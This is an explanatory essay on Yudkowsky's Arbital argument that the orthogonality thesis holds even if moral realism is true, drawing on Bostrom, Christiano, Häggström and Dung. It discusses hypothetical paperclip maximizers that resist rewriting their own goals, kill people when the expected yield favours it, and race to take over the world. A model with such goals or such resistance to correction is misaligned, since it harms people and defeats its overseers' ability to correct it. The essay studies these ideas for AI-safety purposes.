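# Arbital's reply that the orthogonality thesis holds even if moral realism is true

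## What does the Arbital page claim, and what does it leave open about morality?

In his Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some possible superintelligences, machines far more capable than any human, would not pursue what is good, whatever that turns out to be. He is replying to philosophers who believe in objective moral facts and expect a superintelligence to discover what is good and pursue it.

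The philosophers in this dispute are moral realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) opens by comparing the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Both claims purport to report a fact, and each is true if it gets the fact right. Realists hold that some moral claims are true in this way. This dispute concerns what the encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls robust moral realism, which adds that the facts are objective, so Nigel would still be obliged to keep his promise even if he and all his neighbours thought otherwise.

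A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A woman who saves money for a train ticket to visit her brother has several aims, but if she simply enjoys his company, that company is her only final goal among them. Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. A burglar who studies the alarm system before breaking in shows the same skill, so calling someone instrumentally rational doesn't imply that their ends are good.

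The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formalised the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point represents a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions: a very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

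The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it more fully as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, weighting each paperclip by how many seconds it lasts. Bostrom was using the example by 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear who thought of it first. Successive versions of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then a message from Yudkowsky to a mailing list. The goal is deliberately silly because paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war, which isolates the question of whether a very capable agent could want something worthless.

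### The history of the article

Arbital began as an attempt at a successor to Wikipedia. According to LessWrong, the discussion forum that later took over its contents, Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. His article on orthogonality existed by 28 December 2015, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015) left a sceptical comment on it. Yudkowsky was still working on the article in 2017, the year the Arbital project ended. He describes one line of research as it stood in "early 2017", and he revised the article five times in the first four days of that July.

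The article has since had a few smaller changes. Yudkowsky made eight of the ten most recent of its 33 revisions, and Bensinger and a user named Morpheus made the other two. In February 2025 the LessWrong team announced that it had moved Arbital's public contents to the forum, and it put the orthogonality article fourth on its list of recommended reading.

### A claim that at least one such agent is possible

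Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a statement of computer science. He claims that for a goal such as making paperclips, the space of possible designs contains at least one agent that pursues it. This would still be true if some particular design could not have some particular goal. His example of a restricted design is AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework AIXI-tl to care about how many huge diamonds there are in the outside world, but other designs may be able to.

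Yudkowsky argues against what he calls "inevitablist" theses, which are claims about every AI. One such thesis is that any AI, however its makers design it, will end up pursuing only its own survival. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would think the goal over, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. The realist's prediction about superintelligence is also a universal claim, since it covers every sufficiently intelligent agent. One working counterexample would refute any of these claims, so Yudkowsky has the easier side of the argument.

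It also limits what he can conclude. We can't infer from the possibility of a paperclip maximizer how often AI developers will produce one. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the thesis's name contributes to this confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, intelligence and good goals would coincide only by luck, and aligned AI would be extremely unlikely. Neither Bostrom's formulation nor Yudkowsky's supports a claim that strong.

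Yudkowsky's most general argument for the bare existence claim rests on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He concedes that the argument would work equally well for any property. An older copy of the article, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, includes an unfinished section with the blunter concession that the same reasoning would support the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic could grant that such minds exist but expect them to be feeble or defective. To that sceptic, the counting argument establishes at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

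Anton Geraschenko (2016) pressed this point in a comment on the article. He worried that people defend orthogonality under an interpretation that is true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible, without noticing the switch. He compared arguing from the size of the space of minds to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. He thought the space of minds was vast but not arbitrary, and that there were probably theorems showing that enough cognitive power would restrict an agent's goals. Yudkowsky replied that the counting argument was only a first challenge to the habit of asking what "AI" will want, as though it were a single species. He relied more on later arguments, particularly those about agents that keep their goals when they can rewrite themselves.

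Geraschenko is right about the counting argument, and his complaint explains why Yudkowsky claims more than that a paperclip-pursuing mind could exist. A moral realist gives up little by admitting that some crippled or bizarre mind could pursue paperclips forever. Admitting that a mind with no defects could do so would weaken the realist's position.

### The weak form, the strong form and the payment test

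Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal (one that an agent could feasibly work out how to achieve), there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be any more complicated, defective or inefficient than its goal requires.

He explains the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose that aliens came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither question would pose any special difficulty. We would also keep growing food, since starving people make few paperclips, and we would judge which other activities helped, as we do with any large project.

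An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, rather than for payment, has the same two questions to answer, and the answers are no harder to find. So Yudkowsky argues that it could plan as well as we could. He generalises the point to any rule, U, for scoring outcomes. An agent that values high-scoring outcomes for their own sake can be at least as good at bringing them about as you, or a superintelligent version of you, would be if paid to do so.

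He also describes what would make the strong form false. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if some defect of self-reflection kept it from realising how pointless they are. If that defect also made it less intelligent, then a superintelligence without the defect, making paperclips for pay, could outthink it, and the strong form would fail. This is close to what a realist expects. The payment test therefore locates the disagreement fairly precisely but does not settle it. Paid humans can see that paperclips are worthless, and they carry on because they want the money. The dispute is over whether an unpaid agent could see this too and still carry on. Yudkowsky's case that it could depends on a separate argument, that planning for paperclips requires no moral concepts.

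He wants the thesis to hold in practice, as a fact about minds, rather than by definition. When he says that an agent is as tractable as its goal, he counts only the difficulty of finding actions in the outside world that achieve the goal. But an agent also has to make sure that it keeps pursuing that goal and that any successor it builds does too. If those tasks proved unusually hard for every goal except kindness to all sapient life, he would count that as evidence against the thesis.

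It is less clear how much inefficiency the strong form can tolerate. Replying to Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as the systems become more sophisticated. He thought that 99% confidence, the level Yudkowsky defended, was far too high even if the paperclip maximizer only had to be half as efficient as its rivals, though he would still have called that version "very likely". They disagreed about engineering. Christiano did not expect moral insight to make the difference, and he said the inevitablist alternative "doesn't really seem plausible".

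Until November 2023, Yudkowsky stated the strong form of the thesis as the claim that there is no extra difficulty in "creating" an agent to pursue a given goal. He then narrowed it to a claim about the "existence" of such an agent, which is easier to defend and implies less about what engineers can do.

Some goals fall outside the thesis. One is to make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. (A hash function scrambles data into a string that nobody can steer towards a chosen value.) We would have no idea how to begin, however much the aliens offered us. Another is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is self-contradictory. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify their own motive, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips, because they require a particular way of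 thinking as well as a result. "Keep promises purely out of respect for duty" would seem to belong in the same class, so the thesis applies most clearly to goals about how the world turns out. These exceptions don't help the realist much, because making paperclips is a consistent and achievable goal that an agent can have for any reason or none, and one such goal is enough to refute a claim about all intelligent agents.

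### The two practical conclusions

Yudkowsky thinks the thesis is worth defending because two practical claims depend on it: that people can build a nice AI, and that they can also fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own.

He calls orthogonality a key premise for these propositions, but they also need further premises. An agent may exist in the space of possible designs even if no human team can find it. Bostrom notes that his own version of the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and then, as a separate step, that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal. The older copy of Yudkowsky's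 article calls the missing premise "implementation dependence", the claim that the development methods within human reach are varied enough to yield both AIs that share our values and AIs that do not. The notes there describe this claim as the core of the policy argument.

The orthogonality thesis has a hopeful implication that readers often overlook. If intelligence and goals can vary freely, a superintelligence can be kind, at least to the extent that someone offered a billion dollars to be kind could say what that involved and do it. Christiano pointed out that the thesis has to hold for every goal, not only paperclips, and he thought it much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. For instance, powerful systems might be able to pursue only something like an internal reward signal, or systems that seek to spread their own influence might outcompete the rest. The thesis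 could therefore be false for reasons unrelated to goodness, which matters for moral realists who hope it is false.

### What follows about morality

The orthogonality thesis implies very little about right and wrong. Yudkowsky offers it as a description of which agents are possible, and he denies that it implies moral relativism, by which he means the view that no morality is better justified than any other. One can claim that a paperclip maximizer could be built without endorsing its goal or belittling sapient life. Moral obligations, such as the obligation to keep a promise, may still be as real as physical objects.

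Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, but that its original motives would be up to its designers. If so, a machine might describe Nigel's obligation more accurately than any living philosopher and still go on making paperclips. Yudkowsky accepts that this would be impossible under one kind of moral theory, which defines rightness so that nobody can understand what is right without being moved by it.

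## Why would moral facts make no difference to a paperclip maximizer?

Yudkowsky bases his answer on the philosopher David Hume's distinction between claims about what is the case and claims about what ought to be. Hume thought that "I ought to go outside" doesn't follow from the fact that it is sunny outside unless we add a premise such as "it is better to be warm than cold", which already contains an evaluative word.

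Some moral realists think Hume was wrong about this, but Yudkowsky doesn't need him to be right. He needs only the weaker observation that we can answer some questions, which we can call is-questions, without using any notion of better, right or ought. We can find out whether it is sunny by looking out of the window, whatever "better" turns out to mean. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Words such as "better", "good" and "ought" rank actions or outcomes. Leave open what makes such a ranking correct, which could be an objective moral fact.
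2. We can answer is-questions without consulting that ranking.
3. "How many paperclips would this policy produce?" and "Which policy would produce a very large number of paperclips?" are is-questions.
4. A system that keeps answering these two questions, and carries out the policy it finds, is a paperclip maximizer.
5. So a paperclip maximizer need not consult the moral ranking at any point, and it can predict and plan well without doing so.

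Step 5 needs more support than the first four steps give it. An efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run and which problems to spend computing time on, and Yudkowsky admits that these choices seem to require some sort of ranking. He appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. The agent can rank experiments by how many paperclips it expects the results to add. It doesn't need curiosity to study electromagnetism, as long as it understands as well as we do why physics will be useful later. If a more curious agent would make more paperclips, as a critic might argue, a sufficiently capable maximizer would have thought of behaving that way too.

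### Two descriptions of the same agent

On the simpler description, the maximizer has a rival value system. It ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and this ranking guides its choices as goodness guides ours. This makes the agent sound as if it disagrees with us, and a realist will ask whether such an intelligent agent wouldn't see that our values are better justified. If it can't see this, and its reasoning has no defect, then perhaps our values aren't better justified.

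Yudkowsky thinks a second description is more fundamental, in which the agent only answers is-questions about paperclips. It takes a person apart for their atoms because it has worked out that doing so will lead to more paperclips, not because it has judged that the person's life is worth little. If it rewrites its own code, it chooses the new code by the number of paperclips it expects to result, without comparing justifications. The agent has never weighed our values against its own, although the realist's question presupposes that it has and that it came to the wrong verdict.

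For the same reason, we can't learn any ethics by watching a paperclip maximizer. Suppose a brilliant one thinks for a thousand years and goes on making paperclips. Its behaviour wouldn't be evidence that making paperclips is as well justified as doing good, as a relativist might think, because it wasn't investigating that question. This would be true even if the relativist happened to be right.

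Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A yields 10 paperclips and harms nobody, while policy B yields 1,000 paperclips and kills someone. The agent picks B because it yields more paperclips. Now suppose that moral realism is true and the agent learns that B is wrong. Its estimates are still 10 and 1,000, so it still picks B. But if people try to stop wrongdoing, and this gives B a 99.5% chance of producing no paperclips, B's expected yield falls to 0.5% of 1,000, which is 5, and the agent picks A.

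Moral facts can therefore make some difference to a paperclip maximizer, as other useful facts can, because they help it predict what people will do. If the chance of failure dropped below 99%, B's expected yield would rise above 10 and the agent would go back to killing. Someone who cared about the victim would have refused B from the start.

### The Gandhi pill

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal even if it could rewrite itself, whereas a realist might expect it to choose a better goal after enough reflection. He imagines offering Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to commit murder, a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he judges that future by the values he has now. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to rewrite itself to promote the welfare of sapient life, because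 its future self would make fewer paperclips. This tendency to keep one's final goals, even with the power to change them, is called reflective stability.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it would fail, it no longer has the goal. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic adapted one of its examples. Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and she will lose that goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. By the paper's argument, she can ignore the button without ever being irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic answered that she is irrational when she decides not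 to press the button, since she still wants the wall blue and knows that she is making sure it won't be.

The critic seems right about Marian, at least if she cares now about how the wall ends up. An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, whereas an agent that judged each moment by whatever goal it had then would do best to give itself a goal that was very easy to satisfy. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to show that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even random ones, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

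Yudkowsky can lose some of this argument and still defend his thesis, because he needs only one possible agent that keeps its goal, and a paperclip maximizer, by definition, judges the future by its paperclips. The timing problem causes more difficulty for people who want to predict what superintelligences in general will do. It does little to help realists. One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion that a pure egoist might want to stay one even if moral realism is true.

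### Sam Harris's concession

In 2018 Yudkowsky tried the is-question argument on the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, who believes that moral questions have factual answers. In the transcript of their podcast conversation, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, Harris calls the is-ought distinction "ultimately specious". He thinks of morality as a navigation problem in the space of possible experiences, so claims about what we ought to do are really claims about what will happen to conscious creatures. He still grants that a system could have a goal so strange that making it more intelligent would never give it values we would recognise as good. He considers this logically possible and imagines that it is physically possible too.

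Harris then asked why the same description wouldn't fit humans. In his view, humans also work by answering is-questions, but we are so used to phrasing some of them with "ought" that we no longer notice. Yudkowsky allowed that our moral questions might be complicated is-questions about how many people will be happy, but said it is a fact about human minds that the answers can make our fingers and lips move. In a paperclip maximizer, only answers about paperclips have that effect. Harris agreed and could well imagine that such minds might exist.

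So the argument doesn't depend on a gap between facts and values. If Harris is right, we can still distinguish facts about welfare from facts about paperclips, and an agent can act on the paperclip facts alone. Harris was easier to persuade than some realists would be, though, because he never claimed that facts about welfare would motivate every mind that learned them. A realist who did claim this would have had more reason to object.

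### Titanium cubes and the measuring stick

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025, in *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on superintelligence. Their version has tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips, and someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family instead of humans paid by aliens. They argue that for every mind that can work out how to make cubes for pay, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control its actions. Such a mind could probably work out better than humans which action is most moral. It could "ace a written exam on ethics" and then go back to making cubes.

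This part of the restatement doesn't depend on what morality is, but the dialogue before it is less neutral. In it, two birds belong to a species that evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One explains that an alien without a sense of humour helps to show that "funny" is "something in us", though it doesn't prove that no jokes are funny. She says there is no cosmic measuring stick for taste, because "We're the ones who contain the measuring stick". She treats the correctness of nests the same way, and the reader naturally extends the lesson to human morality.

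A robust moral realist can't accept that lesson, because it makes morality depend on a standard we happen to have. The bird example is an answer to the question of what "better" refers to, which Yudkowsky's article had deliberately set aside.

The argument about cubes holds even if there is a cosmic measuring stick, because an AI could read it perfectly and still act on its count of cubes. The dialogue's presentation may mislead readers into thinking that they have to give up moral realism to accept the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a smaller mistake when they say that if we call the AI's goal arbitrary, the AI can call us arbitrary in return. This again describes the AI as having rival values, but an AI that only works out how to make cubes has no opinion about whose goals are arbitrary.

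### Could a brilliant mind believe that 2 + 2 = 5?

Realists often compare moral truths with mathematical ones, which suggests an objection. If these arguments show that a brilliant mind could ignore morality, perhaps they also show that such a mind could get simple arithmetic wrong. Yudkowsky checks each of his arguments against this objection.

He concedes that the argument from the number of possible minds fails the check. A loose version of the argument from Hume also fails. In that version, some mechanism makes a mind rank curing cancer above making paperclips, and a mind with a different mechanism would rank them differently. This is true, but some mechanism also makes a mind answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2, and a different one would make it answer "5".

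Physics contains no "better than" relation between quarks, so we can change how an agent ranks its actions without disturbing its predictions of what quarks will do. We can't isolate arithmetic in this way, because an agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its paperclips and get most of its other predictions wrong too. Instrumental convergence has no counterpart in arithmetic either. An agent that knows how to get more paperclips is as well placed to do science as one that knows how to make more people happy, whereas an agent that can't add is at an obvious disadvantage.

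Goals and false beliefs differ less clearly in their reflective stability. Just as an agent won't want to change its goals, someone who thinks the sky is green won't want to rewrite himself to believe it is blue, because he would expect to end up mistaken. But Yudkowsky argues that a mind which understands how sensors work will want to look at the sky and revise its belief accordingly. An agent that wants paperclips has no comparable reason to let a sensor reading change what it wants, since this wouldn't lead to more paperclips. Finally, there are mathematical designs for agents that will accept any goal the designer supplies, but Yudkowsky knows of no simple and otherwise effective design that lets the designer choose what the agent believes 2 + 2 equals.

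These answers are good, and Yudkowsky could have added a simpler one. The moral counterpart of a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 is a mind that believes murder is right. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have to believe that. It can know that murder is wrong and not care, unless there is some reason why nobody can know this without caring.

### Would the agent be at a disadvantage?

Even if indifference to morality involves no false beliefs, it might have some other disadvantage. In his comments on the article, Geraschenko pointed out that the Gandhi argument shows only that an agent would try to keep its goals. The strong form of the thesis requires that the agent could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

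Yudkowsky's main evidence is that, by early 2017, researchers had described mathematical designs for agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals, whatever those goals were. The designs were impractical because their computing time grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential of the size of the statements they considered. But anyone who thinks that all AIs will come to value sapient life has to claim that researchers can make these designs efficient for that goal but not for paperclips. It is hard to see why that would be true, though the designs don't rule it out.

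In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong lists what anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to claim. There must be some goal for which no efficient agent can exist in the real world. It follows that a being with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to design such an agent, as would a human society with a million years to try. Neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor evolutionary pressure could produce one. A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal itself, and neither could any society of aliens. Armstrong finds all seven claims extraordinarily strong, and he thinks the one about human societies goes against everything we know about human nature.

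That claim is less damaging than it looks. A society that makes paperclips under threat doesn't want them for their own sake. Armstrong can treat it as an agent with that goal only because, by his informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A realist can agree that a threatened society would make paperclips efficiently and still deny that a free and reflective agent would.

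The claims about designers are harder to answer. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong observes that people who wanted an immoral AI would use every method they knew to keep its goals from drifting. Anyone who expects all superintelligences to converge on the same morality must expect these designers to fail, even if they anticipate the convergence.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, which doesn't address efficiency. He then suggested several ways a goal might make a real agent less efficient. A powerful mind might contain internal processes that spread by promoting themselves, and it might need constant effort to keep them working for the mind as a whole. An agent with simple enough values could avoid some of that effort by letting its character drift.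 Goals also use storage and internal communication. If a system devotes only 0.0000001% of these to its goal, the goal can't shape the finest details of its behaviour, and a more complicated goal will require at least slightly more work.

Christiano didn't think small losses would matter much. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive than its rival still has about a 48% chance of winning. He called such a loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

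These are good reasons to be less confident in the strong form than Yudkowsky is, but they don't favour morality. Promoting the welfare of all sapient life is a more complicated goal than making paperclips, so if complicated goals make an agent harder to build, a kind agent would be harder to build than a paperclip maximizer.

A LessWrong writer called lumpenspace took the worry about these disadvantages further in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that no argument would persuade every mind. The post argues against "empirical orthogonality", the expectation that AIs will keep pointless goals through realistic training, self-modification and competition. "Paperclip" is a rough human category, and an agent that wanted paperclips would have to translate it into each new physical theory it adopted.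 It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid these burdens, so lumpenspace expects them to win, but not to be moral or even safe for humans.

Lumpenspace concedes that an agent with a stupid goal might win once and then suppress all its rivals, but argues that keeping that control would still require intelligence. This is plausible, but a paperclip maximizer could keep developing its intelligence to make more paperclips. One commenter doubts that intelligence reliably wins and gives ants as a counterexample. Lumpenspace answers that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

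Other readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents could exist, not which ones competition would favour. This does rescue the weak form. The strong form is more vulnerable to difficulties in keeping a goal, but the difficulties Yudkowsky had in mind wouldn't affect kind agents. The difficulty of translating a goal into a new theory of physics would affect them too, because an agent devoted to sapient life would also have to keep track of what counts as sapient as its theory changed.

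## Would an agent that knows the moral truth have to be moved by it?

Moral realism alone doesn't imply that a superintelligence would behave morally. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to win games of Go. It could work out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, and its likely reaction would be "Yes, but so what". Häggström thinks the machine would be more likely to hold back if the Ten Commandments were the objectively true morality, but it would still have to discover that truth and care about it.

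### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements always motivate the people who make them. Suppose Nigel thinks he ought to keep his promise, and then a friend persuades him that he ought to break it to help a stranger in trouble. We would expect his motivation to change with his judgement. Moral internalists think that being motivated is part of making a sincere moral judgement, so nobody can judge that they ought to do something without having any motivation to do it. On some versions of internalism, the judgement brings a reason rather than a motivation. Moral externalists think that Nigel changes course because he also has a suitable desire, such as the desire to do what is right. Such desires may be deeply rooted in human nature, but someone could lack them.

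The usual test case is the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements but doesn't care about them at all. Externalists say we can easily imagine such a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists generally reply that the amoralist either hasn't mastered moral concepts or isn't using them sincerely. For example, a criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", but mean only that other people call it wrong.

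Depression or exhaustion can leave someone indifferent to a moral judgement they sincerely hold, so many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal, or anyone who is practically rational. These conditions make internalism more plausible for humans but less useful for predicting machines. A paperclip maximizer isn't psychologically normal by human standards, so the first version implies nothing about it. The second applies only if rationality involves more than skill at achieving one's goals, as philosophers influenced by Kant believe. The philosopher Adina Roskies also warns that the second version could be trivially true, if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best.

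### Häggström's argument

We can set out the argument that Häggström considers as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act in accordance with them.
4. So a superintelligence will act morally.

Häggström calls the combination of the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he had already examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of AI goals, and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive".

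He also admits that the argument shows one of his own replies to be circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an agent that switched would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But this assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is what the realist doubts. The Gandhi argument has a similar limitation, because if moral knowledge were itself motivating, a well-informed agent would no longer judge the future by paperclips alone.

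The premise about motivation is much stronger than ordinary internalism. Internalists say that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding. In the earlier choice, one policy yields 10 paperclips and the other yields 1,000 and kills someone. If knowing that killing is wrong moved the agent only as much as losing 100 paperclips would, it would still kill for the extra 990. Bostrom makes the same point when he says that beliefs might motivate an agent and still not stop it from pursuing another aim that it wanted strongly enough. An agent with even a slight moral motivation isn't a pure paperclip maximizer, so a slight motivation that every intelligent agent had to share would refute the orthogonality thesis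 as Yudkowsky states it, though it wouldn't make anyone much safer.

Even full obedience to morality might not be good for humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that only pleasure has value. If that were true, a superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reasons to convert all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

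### How many philosophers accept the premises?

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung notes that the premises are reasonably popular, citing the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism.

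We can't tell from these figures how many people accept both realism and internalism. If the two questions were unrelated, we would expect about 27% of metaethicists to accept both (65.35% of 41.18%). The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung warns, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Some of those who accept both will accept internalism only in a conditional form.

Philosophers in general are about as divided as the specialists. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* reports 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism among the 1,429 who responded. In a comparison with the 2009 survey, internalism went from leading by about five percentage points to trailing by three to four.

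Realists have good reason to be wary of internalism. On Hume's theory of motivation, a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If that is right, and moral judgements always motivate by themselves, then they aren't beliefs and can't be true in the way realists think they are. A realist who wants moral knowledge to motivate every mind therefore has to reject Hume's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as still the dominant view.

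*Against Coercion* (2026) still defends the convergence objection, arguing that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also notes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, even though moral agents are obliged to obey them. Humans are presumably genuine moral agents, and they often do what they know to be wrong. The conclusion would follow if a "genuine moral agent" were by definition one that acts on the moral truth, but then we would need a reason to think every superintelligence would be one.

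### Yudkowsky's concession and six ways to respond

Yudkowsky concedes that orthogonality is incompatible with one kind of moral theory, which he calls universalist moral internalism. On this view, what is right must, by definition, motivate any entity that understands it. He distinguishes this from what he takes to be the usual modern view, that when I call something right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me.

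J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who denied that there were objective values, attributed an extreme version of the universalist view to Plato. On Mackie's reading, Plato's philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power because anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. Moral realists don't have to accept this claim about motivation.

Yudkowsky lists six ways to resolve the conflict. Two of them deny that a fully capable paperclip maximizer is possible. The first is to believe that the reasoning about it has a hidden flaw, but this isn't much of an answer until someone finds the flaw. The second is to reject orthogonality and claim that any paperclip maximizer must have a damaged mind that makes it less capable. This is a real prediction about machines, but it commits anyone who makes it to everything on Armstrong's list of strong claims.

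Two other options change how we describe the agent without changing its abilities. One can refuse to call it intelligent, even while it builds Dyson spheres, which are vast structures for collecting a star's energy. Or one can deny that it truly understands what is right, even if it predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about it. Yudkowsky treats both as cases of the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman does a certain thing and dismisses any Scotsman who does it as not a true one. Redescribing the agent in either way contradicts no evidence, but it also gives us no reason to expect the agent to stop making paperclips.

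The remaining options require a change of mind about ethics. One is nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong. Its drawback is that it implies murder is not wrong. A nihilist might argue that a true moral argument would have to compel everyone, and that no moral argument compels a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky says that this reasoning undermines itself, since a paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether its own goal compels everyone. A nihilist could answer that they don't need the maximizer's agreement to work out what their own words mean. Mackie thought that moral claims presuppose values with a built-in power to motivate, and that the claims are false because no such values exist.

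Finally, a realist can give up universalist moral internalism. They can still believe in moral truth, but can no longer hope that every mind that understands it will be moved by it. This option requires most realists to give up the least, and it fits the rest of Yudkowsky's article best. He says he knows of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments for orthogonality who still defends the universalist view.

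He planned a separate section to answer objections from moral internalism, but the older copy of the article has only a to-do note there. The note lists five of the six options and omits the claim that the agent doesn't truly understand morality, the option many internalists would choose.

A commenter on the article complained that Yudkowsky's treatment of internalism was "slightly inaccurate, or at least misleading". Internalism, as philosophers normally use the term, is a claim about the meaning of moral words, and it is compatible with orthogonality. The commenter recalled that Hume was an internalist. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's unfinished notes, where he writes that a paperclip maximizer would falsify moral internalism but doesn't specify which kind. The commenter also said that internalism and orthogonality together lead to relativism, nihilism or the view that moral judgements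 aren't beliefs. That doesn't follow, because there could be objective moral facts about which a paperclip maximizer never makes a genuine moral judgement.

### The professor who doesn't care

Dung bases his reply to Häggström on this possibility. To make his task harder, he assumes strong internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate without any further condition. He then considers an amoralist, an excellent professor of moral philosophy who has no motivation to behave morally. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist. They deny only that the professor genuinely judges anything to be right or wrong, and they don't base this denial on a lack of intelligence.

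A superintelligence might tell us that killing is wrong and then turn us all into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it didn't make a sincere moral judgement, and Dung writes that this is "not comforting".

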